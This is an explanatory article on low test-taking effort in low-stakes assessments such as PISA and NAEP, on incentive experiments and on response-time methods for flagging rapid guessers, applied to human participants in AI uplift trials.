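# Test-taking effort in low-stakes assessments and the detection of disengaged participants in AI uplift trials

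## Why examinees may not try, and what that does to a score

Test-taking effort is how hard an examinee tries to do their best on a test. It is a concern mainly in low-stakes tests, whose results have little or no consequence for the person taking them. These include international surveys of schooling and most of the tests universities use to check their own teaching. Some examinees do not try on such tests, so their scores understate what they can do. Specialists in educational measurement have methods for identifying these examinees and correcting the scores. Researchers who measure how much AI systems help people with a task have a similar problem, because their participants may not try either.

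An examinee might answer 70% of four-option multiple-choice items correctly when she tries, but try on only 30 of the 40 items in a test. She gets 21 of those 30 right. On the other 10 she clicks an option without reading the question and gets 2.5 right on average. Her expected score is 23.5 out of 40, or about 59%. From that score alone, we can't tell her apart from someone who tried on every item and can answer 59% of them.

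The same calculation works for any examinee. If an examinee gets a share p right when trying and a share g right by chance, and clicks through a share r of the test, the expected score is (1 − r)p + rg, which is r(p − g) below p. In the example, the shortfall is 0.25 × (0.70 − 0.25), or 11 percentage points. An examinee who could answer 90% of the items would lose 16 points by clicking through the same share, and one who could answer only 30% would lose about one. Careless answering therefore lowers the scores of the strongest examinees the most, which narrows the gap between strong and weak examinees as well as reducing the average.

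The examinee in the example is disengaged, meaning she works with too little effort for the result to reflect her ability. Her ten clicks are rapid guesses, which are answers that come too fast for the examinee to have read and considered the item. Disengaged examinees may also stare at the screen for a minute and then pick anything, or stop altogether. Measurement specialists call an answer solution behavior if its response time is long enough to be consistent with trying to solve the item. A daydreamer's slow answer therefore also counts as solution behavior. The time threshold divides fast answers from slow ones on a given item, and how to set it is a separate technical question.

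Wise and Kuhfeld, in *What Happens When Test Takers Disengage?*, give evidence that rapid guesses and slower answers come from different processes. They used data from MAP Growth, the non-profit NWEA's computer test for school pupils. Answers given too fast for anyone to have understood the item were right much less often than slower ones. Pupils with higher achievement were more likely to be right on slower answers, but generally not on rapid guesses. They interpret a rapid guess as an encounter in which the test taker "chose not to be measured". Rapid guessers also favoured the middle options, so their guesses were right about a third of the time when the correct option was B and about a seventh of the time when it was D. The 2.5 lucky answers above therefore assume that correct options are spread evenly across the four positions.

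### Low stakes for whom

A test can matter a great deal to a government even if it does not matter to the teenagers taking it. The clearest example is the OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which more than 760,000 15-year-olds from 91 countries and economies took in 2025. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) describes how ministers scrutinise the outcomes and how disappointing results set off national debate and policy changes. Australia uses the results to track progress towards its national education goals, according to the Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER). Students do not revise for the test, and it does not affect their grades. The OECD's *Annex A8. How much effort did students invest in the PISA test?* notes that they can refuse to take part without penalty, and according to a column on the economics site VoxEU, they never see their individual results.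 At the start of the session, an administrator reads them a script explaining that their answers will help influence education policy and asking them to do their best.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils, is low-stakes partly by law. The U.S. Code prohibits federal agents from using it to rank individual students or teachers, or to reward or sanction students, teachers or schools. Massachusetts's education department (DESE) tells its schools that NAEP never reports results for individual students or schools. According to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), school districts that take federal Title I money, which supports the schooling of poor children, must promise to take part in the grade 4 and grade 8 reading and mathematics tests if the sample includes them. Even in these districts, pupils have no material reason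 to do well.

University program assessments, which test what students learned from a course of study, have the same structure. Finney, Miller and McGoey (2025) explain in *Increasing Expended Effort on Low-Stakes Accountability Tests via Priming* that accreditors use the group results to judge the institution, and that federal funding depends on accreditation. At the university they studied, graduating seniors had to complete a one-hour assessment to receive their diplomas, but they did not need a particular score. Henriques, Leventhal and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Time of Day on Engagement and Performance*, studied 1,397 first-year students who took a compulsory 50-item test of ethical reasoning at home. The university had told them that the result would not affect their grades or transcripts. Among those who started in the morning or afternoon, 11.6% guessed rapidly on at least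 six items, compared with about 14% of those who started in the evening or at night. The difference was not statistically significant.

The OECD found that in 2018, 68% of students across its member countries said they had put less effort into PISA than they would have put into a test that counted towards their grades. Students rated their effort at 8 out of 10 on average, compared with 9 for a test that counted. The education blogger Pedro (2026), in *A PISA puzzle I cannot quite let go of*, cites OECD figures for 2025 showing an average rating of 7.16 out of 10 and almost three-quarters of students saying they would have tried harder for a grade. There is reason to doubt these ratings. In a German experiment that the OECD describes, students took a PISA-type mathematics test under several different conditions, and those in every condition said they would have worked harder under any of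 the others. Students who expect a poor score have a motive to blame it on low effort.

### Expected success, value and cost

The usual explanation for low effort is expectancy-value theory, which Henriques and colleagues trace to work by Eccles and colleagues in 1983. In this theory, a person's effort on a task depends on how likely they think they are to succeed and how much they value the task. Value comes from the personal importance of doing well (attainment value), enjoyment of the task (intrinsic value), and the task's usefulness for the person's other goals (utility value). Cost, such as the time and strain of the work, counts against these. When the cost outweighs the expected benefit, the person disengages.

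A 15-year-old gets no grade or certificate for doing well on a PISA test, so the test has almost no utility value for them, and it takes two hours of concentration. Most students still try, some because they like puzzles and others because they take pride in doing well at anything. A student sitting a university entrance examination may enjoy it no more, but its utility value is large enough to justify the effort.

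Expectancy-value theory also covers examinees who give up because the test looks hopeless. *Why should we worry about low examinee effort?*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, lists excessive demands, mental fatigue, anxiety and lack of self-belief among the reasons for not trying, along with a failure to make clear why trying matters. Giving up for such reasons makes scores harder to correct. The slides say that rapid guessing should ideally have little relation to true achievement, so that the people who guess are a fair sample of all examinees. But the theory predicts that people who expect to fail will try less, and these people often know less.

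In Wise and Kuhfeld's model, examinees decide whether to try on each item separately. They quickly weigh how much effort they are willing and able to give against how much work the item seems to require. If the item seems to require more, they guess rapidly. Both quantities change during a test as the examinee gets bored, tired or interested. Consistent with this model, Wise and Kuhfeld report that few people guess through a whole test, many switch between guessing and trying, and rapid guesses are more common on items that have a lot of reading or look taxing.

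A weakness of any such account is that nobody observes value or cost directly, so one can always explain an examinee's low effort afterwards by saying the cost must have been too high. The account can still be tested on its prediction that people will work harder when success brings them something.

### What low effort threatens

Much of the later work rests on an argument in *Low examinee effort in low-stakes assessment* (Wise and DeMars, 2005). A score is valid for a purpose when the evidence supports the conclusion people draw from it. People usually conclude from a test score that the examinee knows a certain amount, which assumes that the examinee tried. If the examinee did not try, that conclusion is false, however good the test items are. Wise and DeMars supported this argument with a synthesis of earlier research, in which low motivation went with a substantial drop in performance.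 Henriques and colleagues report the drop as an average gap of 0.59 standard deviations between engaged and disengaged students. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical disengaged student scores at about the 28th percentile of the engaged group.

I would not attribute the whole 0.59 to lack of effort. When a study compares students who chose to try with students who chose not to, the gap also includes any difference in knowledge between the groups.

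Comparisons between groups are distorted when effort differs between them, and it often does. Finney and colleagues report that effort is generally lower among students who are further along in their education. Suppose that incoming students can answer 60% of the items on a university's test and all of them try. Seniors can answer 70%, but they click through a quarter of the test, like the examinee in the example, and score 59%. The university would conclude that three years of teaching had achieved nothing. Real seniors do not all behave this way, but Finney and colleagues warn of an error in the same direction. In *Examinee Noneffort and the Validity of Program Assessment Results*, Wise and DeMars (2010) checked three common designs for program assessment and found that a modest amount of rapid guessing had a pronounced effect on the results in each.

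Rios, in *Improving Test-Taking Effort in Low-Stakes Group-Based Educational Testing*, reviews four decades of research and calls low effort a serious threat to the validity of conclusions from such tests. Not everyone treats low effort purely as contamination. The OECD says that PISA measures "what students actually do" in a situation where only the group's performance counts, and that it does not measure their maximum potential. Pedro suggests that a falling willingness to persist with dull tasks may be worth knowing about in its own right. Wise and Kuhfeld accept that rapid guesses may stay in the score when the test is a hurdle the examinee is responsible for clearing, such as a high-stakes proficiency test. These positions are compatible with Wise and DeMars, because validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from a score. Rapid guessing undermines the conclusion that students can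 do 59% of a test, but not the conclusion that they scored 59% on it.

### One item curve

Most large testing programs do not simply count correct answers. They use item response theory (IRT), a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from a person's ability and an item's properties. Each item has a curve. Ability runs along the bottom, with zero for the average examinee and one unit for each standard deviation, and the curve shows how the chance of a correct answer rises with it. The NCME slides use a common version with three item properties:

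P(θ) = c + (1 − c) × e^(Da(θ − b)) / (1 + e^(Da(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty (the ability at which the curve is halfway between its floor and 1), a is how steeply the curve climbs at that point, and c is the floor, the chance that someone with very little ability gets the item right. D is a scaling constant, by convention 1.7. The middle column below gives the curve's values for an item of average difficulty, with b = 0, a = 1 and c = 0.25. The right-hand column gives the chance of a correct answer for someone who clicks at random among four options.

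| Ability | Correct when trying | Correct when clicking at random |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 25% |
| −1 | 37% | 25% |
| 0 | 63% | 25% |
| +1 | 88% | 25% |
| +2 | 98% | 25% |

Scoring uses the curves in reverse, starting from a person's answers and finding the ability that makes them most probable. A wrong answer on this item lowers the estimate because it is between five and six times as likely from a person at −1 (63%) as from a person at +1 (12%). That inference is sound if the person tried. If the person clicked at random, a wrong answer was 75% likely at every level of ability, so it gives no information about their ability. The ordinary model doesn't account for random clicking and lowers the estimate anyway.

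### People in uplift trials

An uplift trial estimates how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, such as fixing a program or planning a laboratory procedure. Researchers randomly assign participants to one of two groups, called arms. The control arm works with ordinary resources, such as web search, and the treatment arm has the AI system as well. Because assignment is random, the two arms should be alike on average in everything except access. The difference between their average results, called the uplift, estimates what access adds.

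Participants in AI uplift trials are in much the same position as the seniors who had to finish an assessment to get their diplomas. The organisers typically pay them to attend, and nothing else they care about depends on whether they succeed. *The Influence of Student Disengagement* (2025) counts data collection for research as a low-stakes setting, along with program evaluations and surveys. In expectancy-value terms, the utility of the session is the fee, which participants receive even for poor work, plus any bonus the researchers offer for success, and the cost can be hours of hard thinking on an unfamiliar subject. A beginner may also see little chance of succeeding.

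Effort is a harder problem in trials than in tests in one respect, because access to an AI system can itself change whether people expect to succeed. A novice in the control arm may decide the task is too hard and stop trying, while a novice in the treatment arm thinks it is doable and keeps going. Or participants in the treatment arm may be the ones who stop trying, and paste in whatever the system produces without reading it. Disengagement can hide a real effect if it occurs in both arms, or create a false one if it occurs mostly in one.

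People volunteer for uplift trials, whereas schools and universities usually assign low-stakes tests to their students, so trial participants may care more about the work. A trial task can also last hours and end in a piece of writing or code. There are then no response times for individual questions to inspect, and the final result can look the same whether a person gave up after ten minutes or struggled all afternoon and failed.

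## What pay, consequences and on-screen warnings do to effort and scores

Students who don't try on a test may also know less than those who do. To isolate the effect of effort on scores, researchers raise the stakes for a randomly chosen group of test-takers and keep them low for the rest.

Most of these experiments raise the stakes with money, and the best of them announce it just before the test. If a school promised in September to pay for correct answers on a test in May, pupils could study more during the year and also try harder on the day, and nobody could tell how much each had raised their scores. Pupils who first hear of the money as they sit down to the test have no time to learn anything new, so any gain has to come from how they work during the session.

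More effort does not always produce a higher score, and several of the experiments changed effort without changing scores. An examinee who has never learned algebra can try harder on an algebra question and still get it wrong. Researchers therefore need to measure effort separately from scores, for example by how many questions people attempt, how quickly they answer, or how hard they say they tried.

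### Paying students on NAEP

The people who run NAEP have long worried about its 12th-graders, who are about to leave school. According to NCES's *Clarification, materials for special study, and responses to questions*, a task force set up to improve participation decided that it also had to address 12th-graders' motivation.

Early attempts to pay students had mixed results. O'Neil, Sugrue and colleagues (1997), in *Final report of experimental studies on motivation and NAEP test performance*, found few significant differences in performance, except in a group of 8th-graders who earned money according to how many questions they got right. According to the abstract of *Monetary Incentives for Low-Stakes Tests* (O'Neil, Abedi and colleagues, 2004), a $10 incentive did not improve 12th-graders' performance.

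Braun, Kirsch and Yamamoto (2011), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Monetary Incentives on Performance*, ran an experiment on the grade 12 NAEP reading test. It included 2,600 seniors from 59 schools in seven states, according to the Fordham Institute (2010). The researchers randomly assigned students within each school to three groups. The control group got nothing. The second group got $20 at the start of the session, regardless of how they did. The third group got $5 at the start and could earn another $15 for each of two questions that the researchers would pick at random.

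Paying for correct answers on two randomly chosen questions gives a student a reason to try on all of them, because she doesn't know which two will count, and it caps her payment at $35. A student who expects to get half the questions right can expect 5 + 0.5 × 30 = $20, the same as a student in the second group. For her, the two offers differ only in whether the money depends on her answers.

Both payments raised scores, and Education Week (2010) reports that the payment for correct answers raised them more. The Education Writers Association's *Nation's Report Card* puts the gains at over 5 points on the NAEP scale. That is roughly an eighth of a standard deviation, which is a little under 40 points for grade 12 reading scores. Struggling students gained less. The schools in the experiment had slightly stronger students than NAEP's own sample, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to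 the national results.

The gain from the fixed $20 is surprising because those students could have clicked through the test and kept the money. On a strict reading of expectancy-value theory, they had no more reason to try than the control group. Perhaps an unexpected gift made them feel they owed the researchers something. If so, the effect may not extend to uplift trials, which usually pay a fee agreed in advance.

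### An envelope of dollar bills

Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, ran a similar experiment with PISA mathematics questions in two high schools in the United States and four in Shanghai. Shanghai had come first in mathematics in PISA 2012, and the United States 36th. An earlier version of the paper (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2017) describes the design in detail. Students had 25 minutes to answer 13 multiple-choice questions and 12 questions that required them to write in the answer.

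All students knew beforehand only that they would take part in an experiment on decision-making. Just before the test, each American student in the paid group received an envelope holding 25 one-dollar bills. The researchers said the money was theirs, but that they would have to give back a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. Students returned what they owed as soon as the test ended. Students in Shanghai received 90 renminbi on the same terms, an amount the researchers set by comparing Big Mac prices in the two countries. The control group took the test without pay.

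The researchers gave students the money before the test because earlier work suggested that people respond more to a possible loss than to an equal gain, and because students can be sure of cash they are already holding. No group was due to be paid afterwards, so we can't tell from the experiment how much paying in advance added to the effect of the $25.

The 447 American students got 1.36 to 1.59 more questions right with the money than without it (0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations), depending on which background characteristics the analysis controlled for. In Shanghai, the first 280 students improved by about a quarter of a question, which was not statistically significant. According to the study's registry entry, Gneezy (2018), the researchers returned in 2018 and increased the Shanghai sample to 656 students. The published paper still found no improvement there.

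The American answers also show how the money worked. The table gives the effect of the money in percentage points.

| What changed in the U.S. schools | All questions | Questions 1–13 | Questions 14–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions attempted | +4 | about 0 | +10 |
| Share right, of those attempted | +4 | about +4 | about +4 |
| Share right, of all questions | +5 | +3 | +8 |

The test had no penalty for a wrong answer, so a student who cared about the score would answer everything. Unpaid American students attempted most of the early questions and then left more and more of them blank. Paying students mainly affected whether they kept going. It also raised the share of attempted answers that were right, which would have fallen if the money had encouraged students to fill the blanks with guesses.

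Gneezy and colleagues also used earlier exam results and background to predict how each American student would score without pay. Paid students at every predicted level attempted more questions. Those predicted to score below about 11 out of 25 got hardly any more right, while students close to the American average gained the most. The weakest students seem to have tried harder on questions they did not know how to answer.

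The working paper estimates that the same response in the real PISA would raise the American mathematics result by 22 to 24 points, enough to move the country from 36th to 19th in 2012. This estimate is fragile because it extrapolates from students at a private boarding school and one public school to the whole country, and assumes that students in other countries would still take the test without pay.

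### Why the same money moves some people and not others

Gneezy and colleagues think Shanghai students did not respond because they were already working about as hard as they could. To model this, let m be the value a student places on each extra unit of effort for her own reasons, such as pride, and let p be the value the payment adds. Each further unit of effort is a greater burden than the last, because concentrating gets harder the longer and more intensely she does it. She keeps adding effort until the burden of one more unit equals m + p.

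Suppose the burden of one more unit of effort is e², where e is the effort a student is already making, so her effort settles at the square root of m + p. A student with m = 1 makes one unit of effort without pay, and a payment of p = 3 doubles it to two. A student with m = 16 makes four units without pay, and the same payment raises that to about 4.4. The payment adds much less effort for the student who cared more to begin with.

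This explanation works only if extra effort becomes very hard near the top, because of something like a limit on attention. If the difficulty of adding one more unit of effort rose at a constant rate, the payment would add the same amount of effort for both students. Such a limit seems reasonable for a 25-minute mathematics test. There is also some direct evidence for it, since students in Shanghai attempted the last questions about as often without pay as with it.

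Another possible explanation is that students in Shanghai had far less room to improve, since unpaid students there got 20.5 questions right on average, against 10.2 in the United States. Gneezy and colleagues reply that the largest gain in their first Shanghai sample came from the school with the best students, who had the least room to improve. The study could also easily have missed a small effect, such as a gain of half a question. According to its registry entry, it could reliably detect only gains of about one question or more in Shanghai, a third of a standard deviation there.

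The working paper attributes the difference to culture, citing research on the weight that East Asian families give to diligence. The experiment shows that students in these schools responded differently, but it can't separate culture from how the schools teach, how often their students sit tests, or which students attend them.

### The meta-analysis that its authors withdrew

For over a decade, the standard estimate of how much motivation affects test scores came from *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011), which combined experiments that randomly assigned people to take an intelligence test with or without a material incentive. Across 46 samples and 2,008 people, incentives raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or almost 10 IQ points. The gain was 0.94 standard deviations for people with below-average IQs and 0.26 for people with above-average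 IQs. Large rewards raised scores by 1.63 standard deviations and small ones by 0.16.

One of the studies in the analysis was fraudulent. Stephen Breuning, a child psychologist, reported in 1978 that record albums, tickets to sporting events and portable radios raised IQ scores. In 1987 the U.S. National Institute of Mental Health found that he had fabricated results in other work. The journal that published the 1978 study eventually retracted it. According to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025), Duckworth and her co-authors learned of this in January 2025, redid their analysis and withdrew their own paper.

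*The Impact of Motivation on IQ* (Warne, 2025) gives the revised numbers. Warne, the psychologist who had asked for the retraction of Breuning's study, had asked only for a published note of concern about the meta-analysis, so that its authors could correct it.

| Estimate of what incentives add | Standard deviations | IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| As published in 2011 | 0.64 | 9.6 |
| Without Breuning's study | 0.47 | 7.1 |
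| Also corrected for publication bias | 0.16 | 2.4 |

Publication bias arises when journals are more likely to print studies that find an effect, which makes the effect look larger than it is. The correction in the last row, trim-and-fill, checks whether small studies with large effects lack counterparts with small effects, adds the missing counterparts and recalculates the average. After this correction, the uncertainty range included zero. The method is rough when studies differ as much as these did, so I would take 0.16 as a sign that the effect is much smaller than 0.64 and not as a precise estimate.

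The retraction probably also undermines the claim that low scorers gain most. Breuning's study provided almost a quarter of the data, reported unusually large effects, and used high-school students in special education classes, most of whom would have counted in the below-average group. In both the NAEP and PISA experiments, weaker students gained less. The remaining studies are also old and mostly about children. Gignac (2018) notes that only two of the 46 samples were of adults, and suspects that money helps adults only on simple tests of speed.

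Newer experiments also find small average gains. Bates and Gignac (2022) offered money to 1,351 adults in three online studies, and by Warne's account their scores rose by about 2.5 IQ points. Warne, writing on the website of an online IQ test he was promoting, concludes that unmotivated examinees are no threat to IQ scores. That goes further than the evidence, because some scores can be far too low even when the average gain is small. If one examinee in ten isn't trying and would gain 1.6 standard deviations from an incentive, while the other nine would gain nothing, the average gain is only 0.16 standard deviations.

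### What people report about their effort

People say they care more about a test when it has real consequences. Duckworth and colleagues cite a comparison in which job applicants rated their motivation on an employment test 0.92 standard deviations higher than people who already had the job. They caution that people usually give such ratings after the test and may be describing how well they think they did.

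Bates (2025), in *Is Trying Harder Enough?*, tested this by asking 393 adults about their effort before and after a 90-second reasoning test. Their scores had almost no relation to how hard they intended to try (a coefficient of 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match), but were related to how hard they later said they had tried (0.24). The second result may well arise because people who have just found a test easy remember having made a good effort.

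In Bates's second study, 500 adults took a ten-question puzzle test with a three-minute limit. A randomly chosen half could earn £2 by beating their first score on a second version of the test. This group said beforehand that they would try harder, but the estimated effect of effort on scores was close to zero. A third study of 1,237 people gave a similar result. Bates concludes that effort does not raise cognitive scores at all and suggests that this may be a basic principle of how the mind works.

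The data do not support such a strong claim. The bonus changed people's stated effort only a little, so it is hard to estimate what a larger change would do. In the third study, the range of plausible values for the effect of effort ran from −0.07 to 0.62, and the upper end would be a large effect. The participants also had reasons to try without the bonus. Bates recruited them through Prolific, an online service that records approvals and complaints for each participant. A three-minute test also leaves little time to get bored. In the PISA experiment, by contrast, the paid American students gained mostly in the second half of a 25-minute test, after unpaid students had begun to give up.

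### Warnings and alerts

Testing programs can't usually pay their examinees. O'Neil and colleagues made this point about NAEP in 1997, after finding that money worked for some 8th-graders, and suggested looking for other rewards. Rios's 2021 meta-analysis combined studies with control groups that had tried to raise effort on low-stakes tests. External incentives such as money helped the most, followed by making the test seem more relevant to students. Changing the test's design and promising feedback had no reliable effect on average. Each of these averages covers quite different interventions, though, and some of them work only on certain examinees.

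Wise, Bhola and Yang (2006), in *Taking the Time to Improve the Validity of Low-Stakes Tests*, built a computer test that compares each response time with a threshold for that item and warns examinees during the test if they repeatedly guess rapidly. In their experiment, people who took this version tried harder than people who took an ordinary computer test, and their scores were a more valid measure of what they knew. Once the software exists, the method costs almost nothing, and it doesn't interrupt people who are trying.

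However, an examinee can obey a warning without trying. If the screen tells her that she is answering too quickly, she can wait 20 seconds before each guess. The software will then count her answers as solution behavior and her measured effort will rise, but she will still be right only about one time in four. Longer response times after a warning are therefore weak evidence of more effort. It would be better evidence if warned examinees got more questions right than unwarned examinees who had made the same run of rapid guesses.

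Other systems alert the proctor, the adult supervising the test, who can then speak to the pupil. In a 2019 study by Wise, Kuhfeld and Soland, pupils tended to be more engaged and do better after an alert, and their scores agreed more closely with other evidence of what they knew. A person standing next to the desk is harder to ignore than a message and can find out whether the pupil is ill or upset. Because alerts go out when pupils are doing badly, some would have recovered anyway, so these gains also need a comparison with similar pupils whose proctors received no alert. Alerts are not much use for tests that people take at home. Henriques and colleagues cite research that links unproctored computer tests to more rapid guessing.

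### Shorter tests and the time of day

If examinees lose interest as a test goes on, a shorter test should keep them more engaged. Henriques (2025) tested this in a master's thesis by randomly assigning students to take a full 66-item test, only the first 33 items, or only the last 33. Students who took only the first half showed no more effort and scored no higher than those who took the full test. Students who took only the second half tried harder and scored higher than the full-test group.

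This result makes sense if most of the lost effort comes late. Students who take only the first 33 items are as fresh when they answer them as students who take all 66. But students who take the full test reach the last 33 items tired, while students who take only that half start it fresh. Gneezy and colleagues found the same decline in PISA, where American students in 2009 were about 6 percentage points less likely to answer a mathematics question correctly if it came at the end of the test instead of the beginning.

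A program can shorten the test without dropping any content by giving different students different parts of it, and still estimate how the whole group does on all 66 items. This suits a university that wants to know its students' average performance, but it is less suitable for individual students because a score from 33 items is less precise than one from 66.

Testing earlier in the day costs even less, but the evidence that it helps is weaker. Henriques and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Wise and others of pupils in grades 3 to 9, whose schools assigned their start times. Among 9th-graders taking the reading test, the software flagged 4.1% as disengaged at 7 a.m. and 11.6% at 2 p.m. In mathematics, the figures were 1.7% and 4.6%. Scores also fell over the day. A 2024 study of grades 2 to 8 also found more rapid guessing later in the day.

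University students in the 2026 study by Henriques and colleagues chose when to take the test. Those who started in the morning made 3.0 rapid guesses on average over 50 items, and those who started at night made 4.0. Henriques and colleagues describe the evening and night students as less engaged, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The difference in scores was clearer, with students who started in the morning or afternoon getting over one more question right than those who started later. The gap was almost the same after excluding everyone who guessed rapidly on more than a tenth of the test.

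Rapid guessing therefore explains little of the gap. Tired students may work slowly and badly, which response times would not reveal. Or students who take a test at ten at night may be more likely to have full-time jobs, for example, and might score just as low on a Saturday morning.

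## Identifying rapid guesses from response times

To count rapid guesses at ten at night, Henriques and colleagues relied on a time threshold, below which a response is classed as a guess. Every figure for rapid guessing depends on this threshold. If researchers set it too low, they count some guesses as honest attempts, and if they set it too high, they label some quick students as not trying.

The idea comes from research on timed tests, where people who run short of time guess quickly on the last items. Schnipke and Scrams (1997) modelled the time examinees took on each item as a mix of solution behavior, with long and varied times, and rapid guessing, with very short ones. They used a single distribution of rapid-guessing times for all examinees and items, which makes sense because someone who doesn't read the question takes no longer over a hard item than over an easy one.

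Wise and Kong (2005) applied the idea to low-stakes tests without tight time limits. Examinees had plenty of time left, so Wise and Kong took very fast answers as a sign of low effort rather than time pressure. The computer records response times without interrupting the test. Examinees usually don't know about the recording, so they have no reason to adjust their times to look diligent, as they might adjust ratings of their own effort.

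Examinees may guess rapidly because they lack time or motivation. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a third reason, that an examinee may glance at an item, see that she can't do it and guess at once. Her decision to guess is then evidence about what she knows, although the answer she guesses is not.

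### Response time effort

Wise and Kong turned response times into a measure of each person's effort in two steps. The first classifies every answer:

SB_ij = 1 if t_ij ≥ T_i, and 0 otherwise

Here t_ij is the time examinee j spent on item i, and T_i is the threshold for that item. SB stands for solution behavior. The second step averages these ones and zeros over the k items of the test to give the examinee's response time effort (RTE):

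RTE_j = (SB_1j + SB_2j + … + SB_kj) / k

Suppose examinees spend 60 seconds on an item on average, and the researchers set each threshold at 10% of the item's average time, which is 6 seconds for this item. An answer given in 4 seconds is coded 0, as a rapid guess, and one given in 7 seconds is coded 1. A student who answers 6 of 40 items faster than their thresholds has a response time effort (RTE) of 34/40, or 0.85. In a practice called motivation filtering, researchers commonly remove anyone whose RTE is below 0.90. On this test, that means anyone with more than four rapid guesses, including this student.

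Some distorted scores still pass the 0.90 cutoff. A student who gets 70% right when trying can guess on a tenth of the test, score 4.5 percentage points lower and still meet the cutoff.

Researchers adjust the cutoff to suit their data. Meyer, Griston and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing*, tested a 20-question survey on students who typically got credit for taking part but not for correct answers. They chose a cutoff of 0.80, which allows four rapid guesses, rather than 0.90, which allows two, because students could leave the page and come back, making the recorded times less reliable than those from a supervised test. This removed 6.5% of the sufficiently complete responses.

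### A fixed number of seconds

The simplest method uses the same threshold for every item. According to *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked*, 3 seconds is a common rule of thumb, though the threshold depends on how much there is to read. Meyer and colleagues compared several methods and chose 5 seconds.

A fixed threshold assumes that nobody can read and consider any item on the test in less than that time. Someone who reads four words a second gets through 12 words in 3 seconds. If a test includes both "What is 7 × 8?" and a question about a page of text, a 3-second threshold may be too long for the first and is certainly too short for the second. But a fixed threshold needs no data on how long people usually take, so researchers can apply it to a small sample or a new test.

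### The gap between two peaks

Wise and Kong drew a histogram of response times for each item. Nearly all had two peaks, the first below 10 seconds. Setting a threshold from such a histogram means finding the gap between the rapid guesses and the real attempts.

The approach relies on guesses and genuine attempts taking clearly different amounts of time. If only a few people guess, or if some people who try are nearly as fast as the guessers, the chart shows no separate early peak. Two people may also read the same chart differently, and a testing program with thousands of items cannot inspect a chart for each one.

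A computer can also look for the gap between rapid guesses and slower answers. *Question Type, Cognitive Load, and CEFR Alignment* (Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) did this with data from 291 Japanese junior high school students who used an English grammar app. The app awarded points for fast and accurate answers and ranked students on a leaderboard, which may have encouraged some of them to click without reading. The researchers drew a smooth curve through the response times for multiple-choice questions and put the threshold at its first dip, 1.04 seconds. They dropped the 5,662 faster answers as rapid guesses, about three in ten, and kept 12,892. Response times had no early peak on questions where students typed a word or dragged words into place, and only three of those answers took less than a second. This fits the idea that the early peak on multiple-choice questions consists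 of guesses, although typing and dragging also take longer.

### A tenth of the average time

Wise and Ma (2012) set thresholds for a computer-adaptive test, which draws on thousands of items because it chooses each pupil's next item based on their earlier answers. Each threshold was 10% of the average time people spent on the item, up to a maximum of 10 seconds. An item that takes 30 seconds on average has a threshold of 3 seconds, and one that takes 150 seconds has a threshold of 10 seconds instead of 15. They chose 10% because answers faster than that were right about as often as random guesses, and because the rule flagged largely the same answers as people did when they inspected the charts.

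*Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* reports the thresholds the rule produced for the items of a test with 5,109 test-takers. They ranged from 1.78 to 5.15 seconds, with a median of 2.99. The typical item had almost the same threshold as under the 3-second rule, but the longest threshold was nearly three times the shortest. Thresholds calculated separately for supervised and unsupervised test-takers were similar.

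The 10% rule assumes that the least time anyone needs to consider an item is always the same fraction of the average time. On an item with one short sentence and a long calculation, the rule can wrongly flag a student who spots a shortcut and finishes in under a tenth of the average time. On an item with a lot of text, which nobody can read in a tenth of the average time, it can miss guesses. Researchers have worried more about missing guesses, and some use 15%, 20% or 30% instead. *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* compares several percentages against other ways of checking a threshold, to catch as many guesses as possible without flagging people who were trying.

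The average also depends on how many people guess. If everyone tries and takes 60 seconds, the threshold is 6 seconds. If 30% of examinees instead click through in 2 seconds, the average falls to 42.6 seconds and the threshold to 4.3 seconds, so more guessing makes the rule more lenient. Long pauses raise the average and make the rule stricter, so *Onset* first capped extremely long times.

### Two overlapping distributions

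Response times usually bunch together at the short end and have a long tail of slow answers. If we take their logarithms, the times often follow something close to a bell curve, which means that the original times have a log-normal distribution. Rios and Guo (2020) used this to formalise the search for a gap. They treated the logarithms of the response times, y, as a mix of two bell curves:

g(y) = π f₁(y) + (1 − π) f₂(y)

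f₁ is the curve for disengaged answers, f₂ is the curve for engaged ones, and π is the share of answers that are disengaged. Software finds the values of π and of each curve's average and spread that best fit the data. It then converts the result back into seconds and sets the threshold at the lowest point between the two peaks. Researchers usually check first that two curves fit the data better than one. If two don't fit better, the item gets no threshold.

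Because the method uses the shape of the whole distribution, it can find a gap that isn't visible on a chart. But among people who are trying, the two fitted curves may separate those who know the answer immediately from those who have to work it out, instead of separating guessers from everyone else. Rios and Guo found many thresholds well above 10 seconds. They didn't regard this as a failure, because they wanted to include forms of low effort other than rapid guessing.

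### Where accuracy rises above chance

Guo and colleagues (2016) used whether the answers were right. For each time t, they calculated the share of correct answers among everyone who took t seconds or less:

CUMP(t) = correct answers given within t seconds / all answers given within t seconds

If the fastest answers are random guesses, this share starts near the chance level, which is 25% for four options. It rises as the calculation takes in people who were trying. The threshold is the last time at which the share is still no higher than chance. In this made-up example, the threshold is 4 seconds:

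| Answered within | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 40 | 9 | 23% |
| 4 seconds | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| 6 seconds | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 140 | 60 | 43% |

This method works without two peaks in the response times, but it assumes that rapid guesses are right at exactly the chance rate. Guessers favour the middle options, so on an item whose correct option is B, the share of correct answers may never fall to 25%, and the method then gives no threshold. It also works poorly when an item is so hard that people who try do little better than chance. The share then stays near 25% at every speed, and the last point where it reaches 25% may be among slow answers from people who were trying.

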